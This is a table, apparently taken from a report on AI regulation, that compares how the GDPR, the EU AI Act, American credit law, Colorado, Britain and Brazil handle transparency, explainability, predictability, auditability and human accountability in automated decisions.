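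The table compares the main rules. For the AI Act, it shows the duties that start in December 2027, as well as Article 86.

| Requirement | GDPR | AI Act | American credit law | Colorado, from January 2027 | Britain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Notice of solely automated decisions and their logic | Instructions for deployers; notice to the person | Notice of the refusal | Notice that automated technology is in use | Notice of significant automated decisions | Criteria and procedures on request |
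| Explainability | The procedure and principles actually applied, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Specific principal reasons | A plain description of the decision and the technology's role | Information about the logic; fuller guidance from the ICO | Clear information, subject to trade secrets |
| Predictability | Accurate data and general information in advance | Accuracy and consistent performance | No such duty | No such duty | Much as under the GDPR | No such duty |
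| Auditability | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance | Logs and technical documents, but self-assessment for credit | Lenders keep application records for 25 months | Companies keep records of compliance | Much as under the GDPR | The authority may audit if a company pleads secrecy |
| Human accountability | A responsible organisation, and human intervention on request | A named signatory and competent overseers | The lender is liable for violations | Human review on request, within limits | A responsible organisation, and human intervention on request | A responsible organisation; review need not involve a person |
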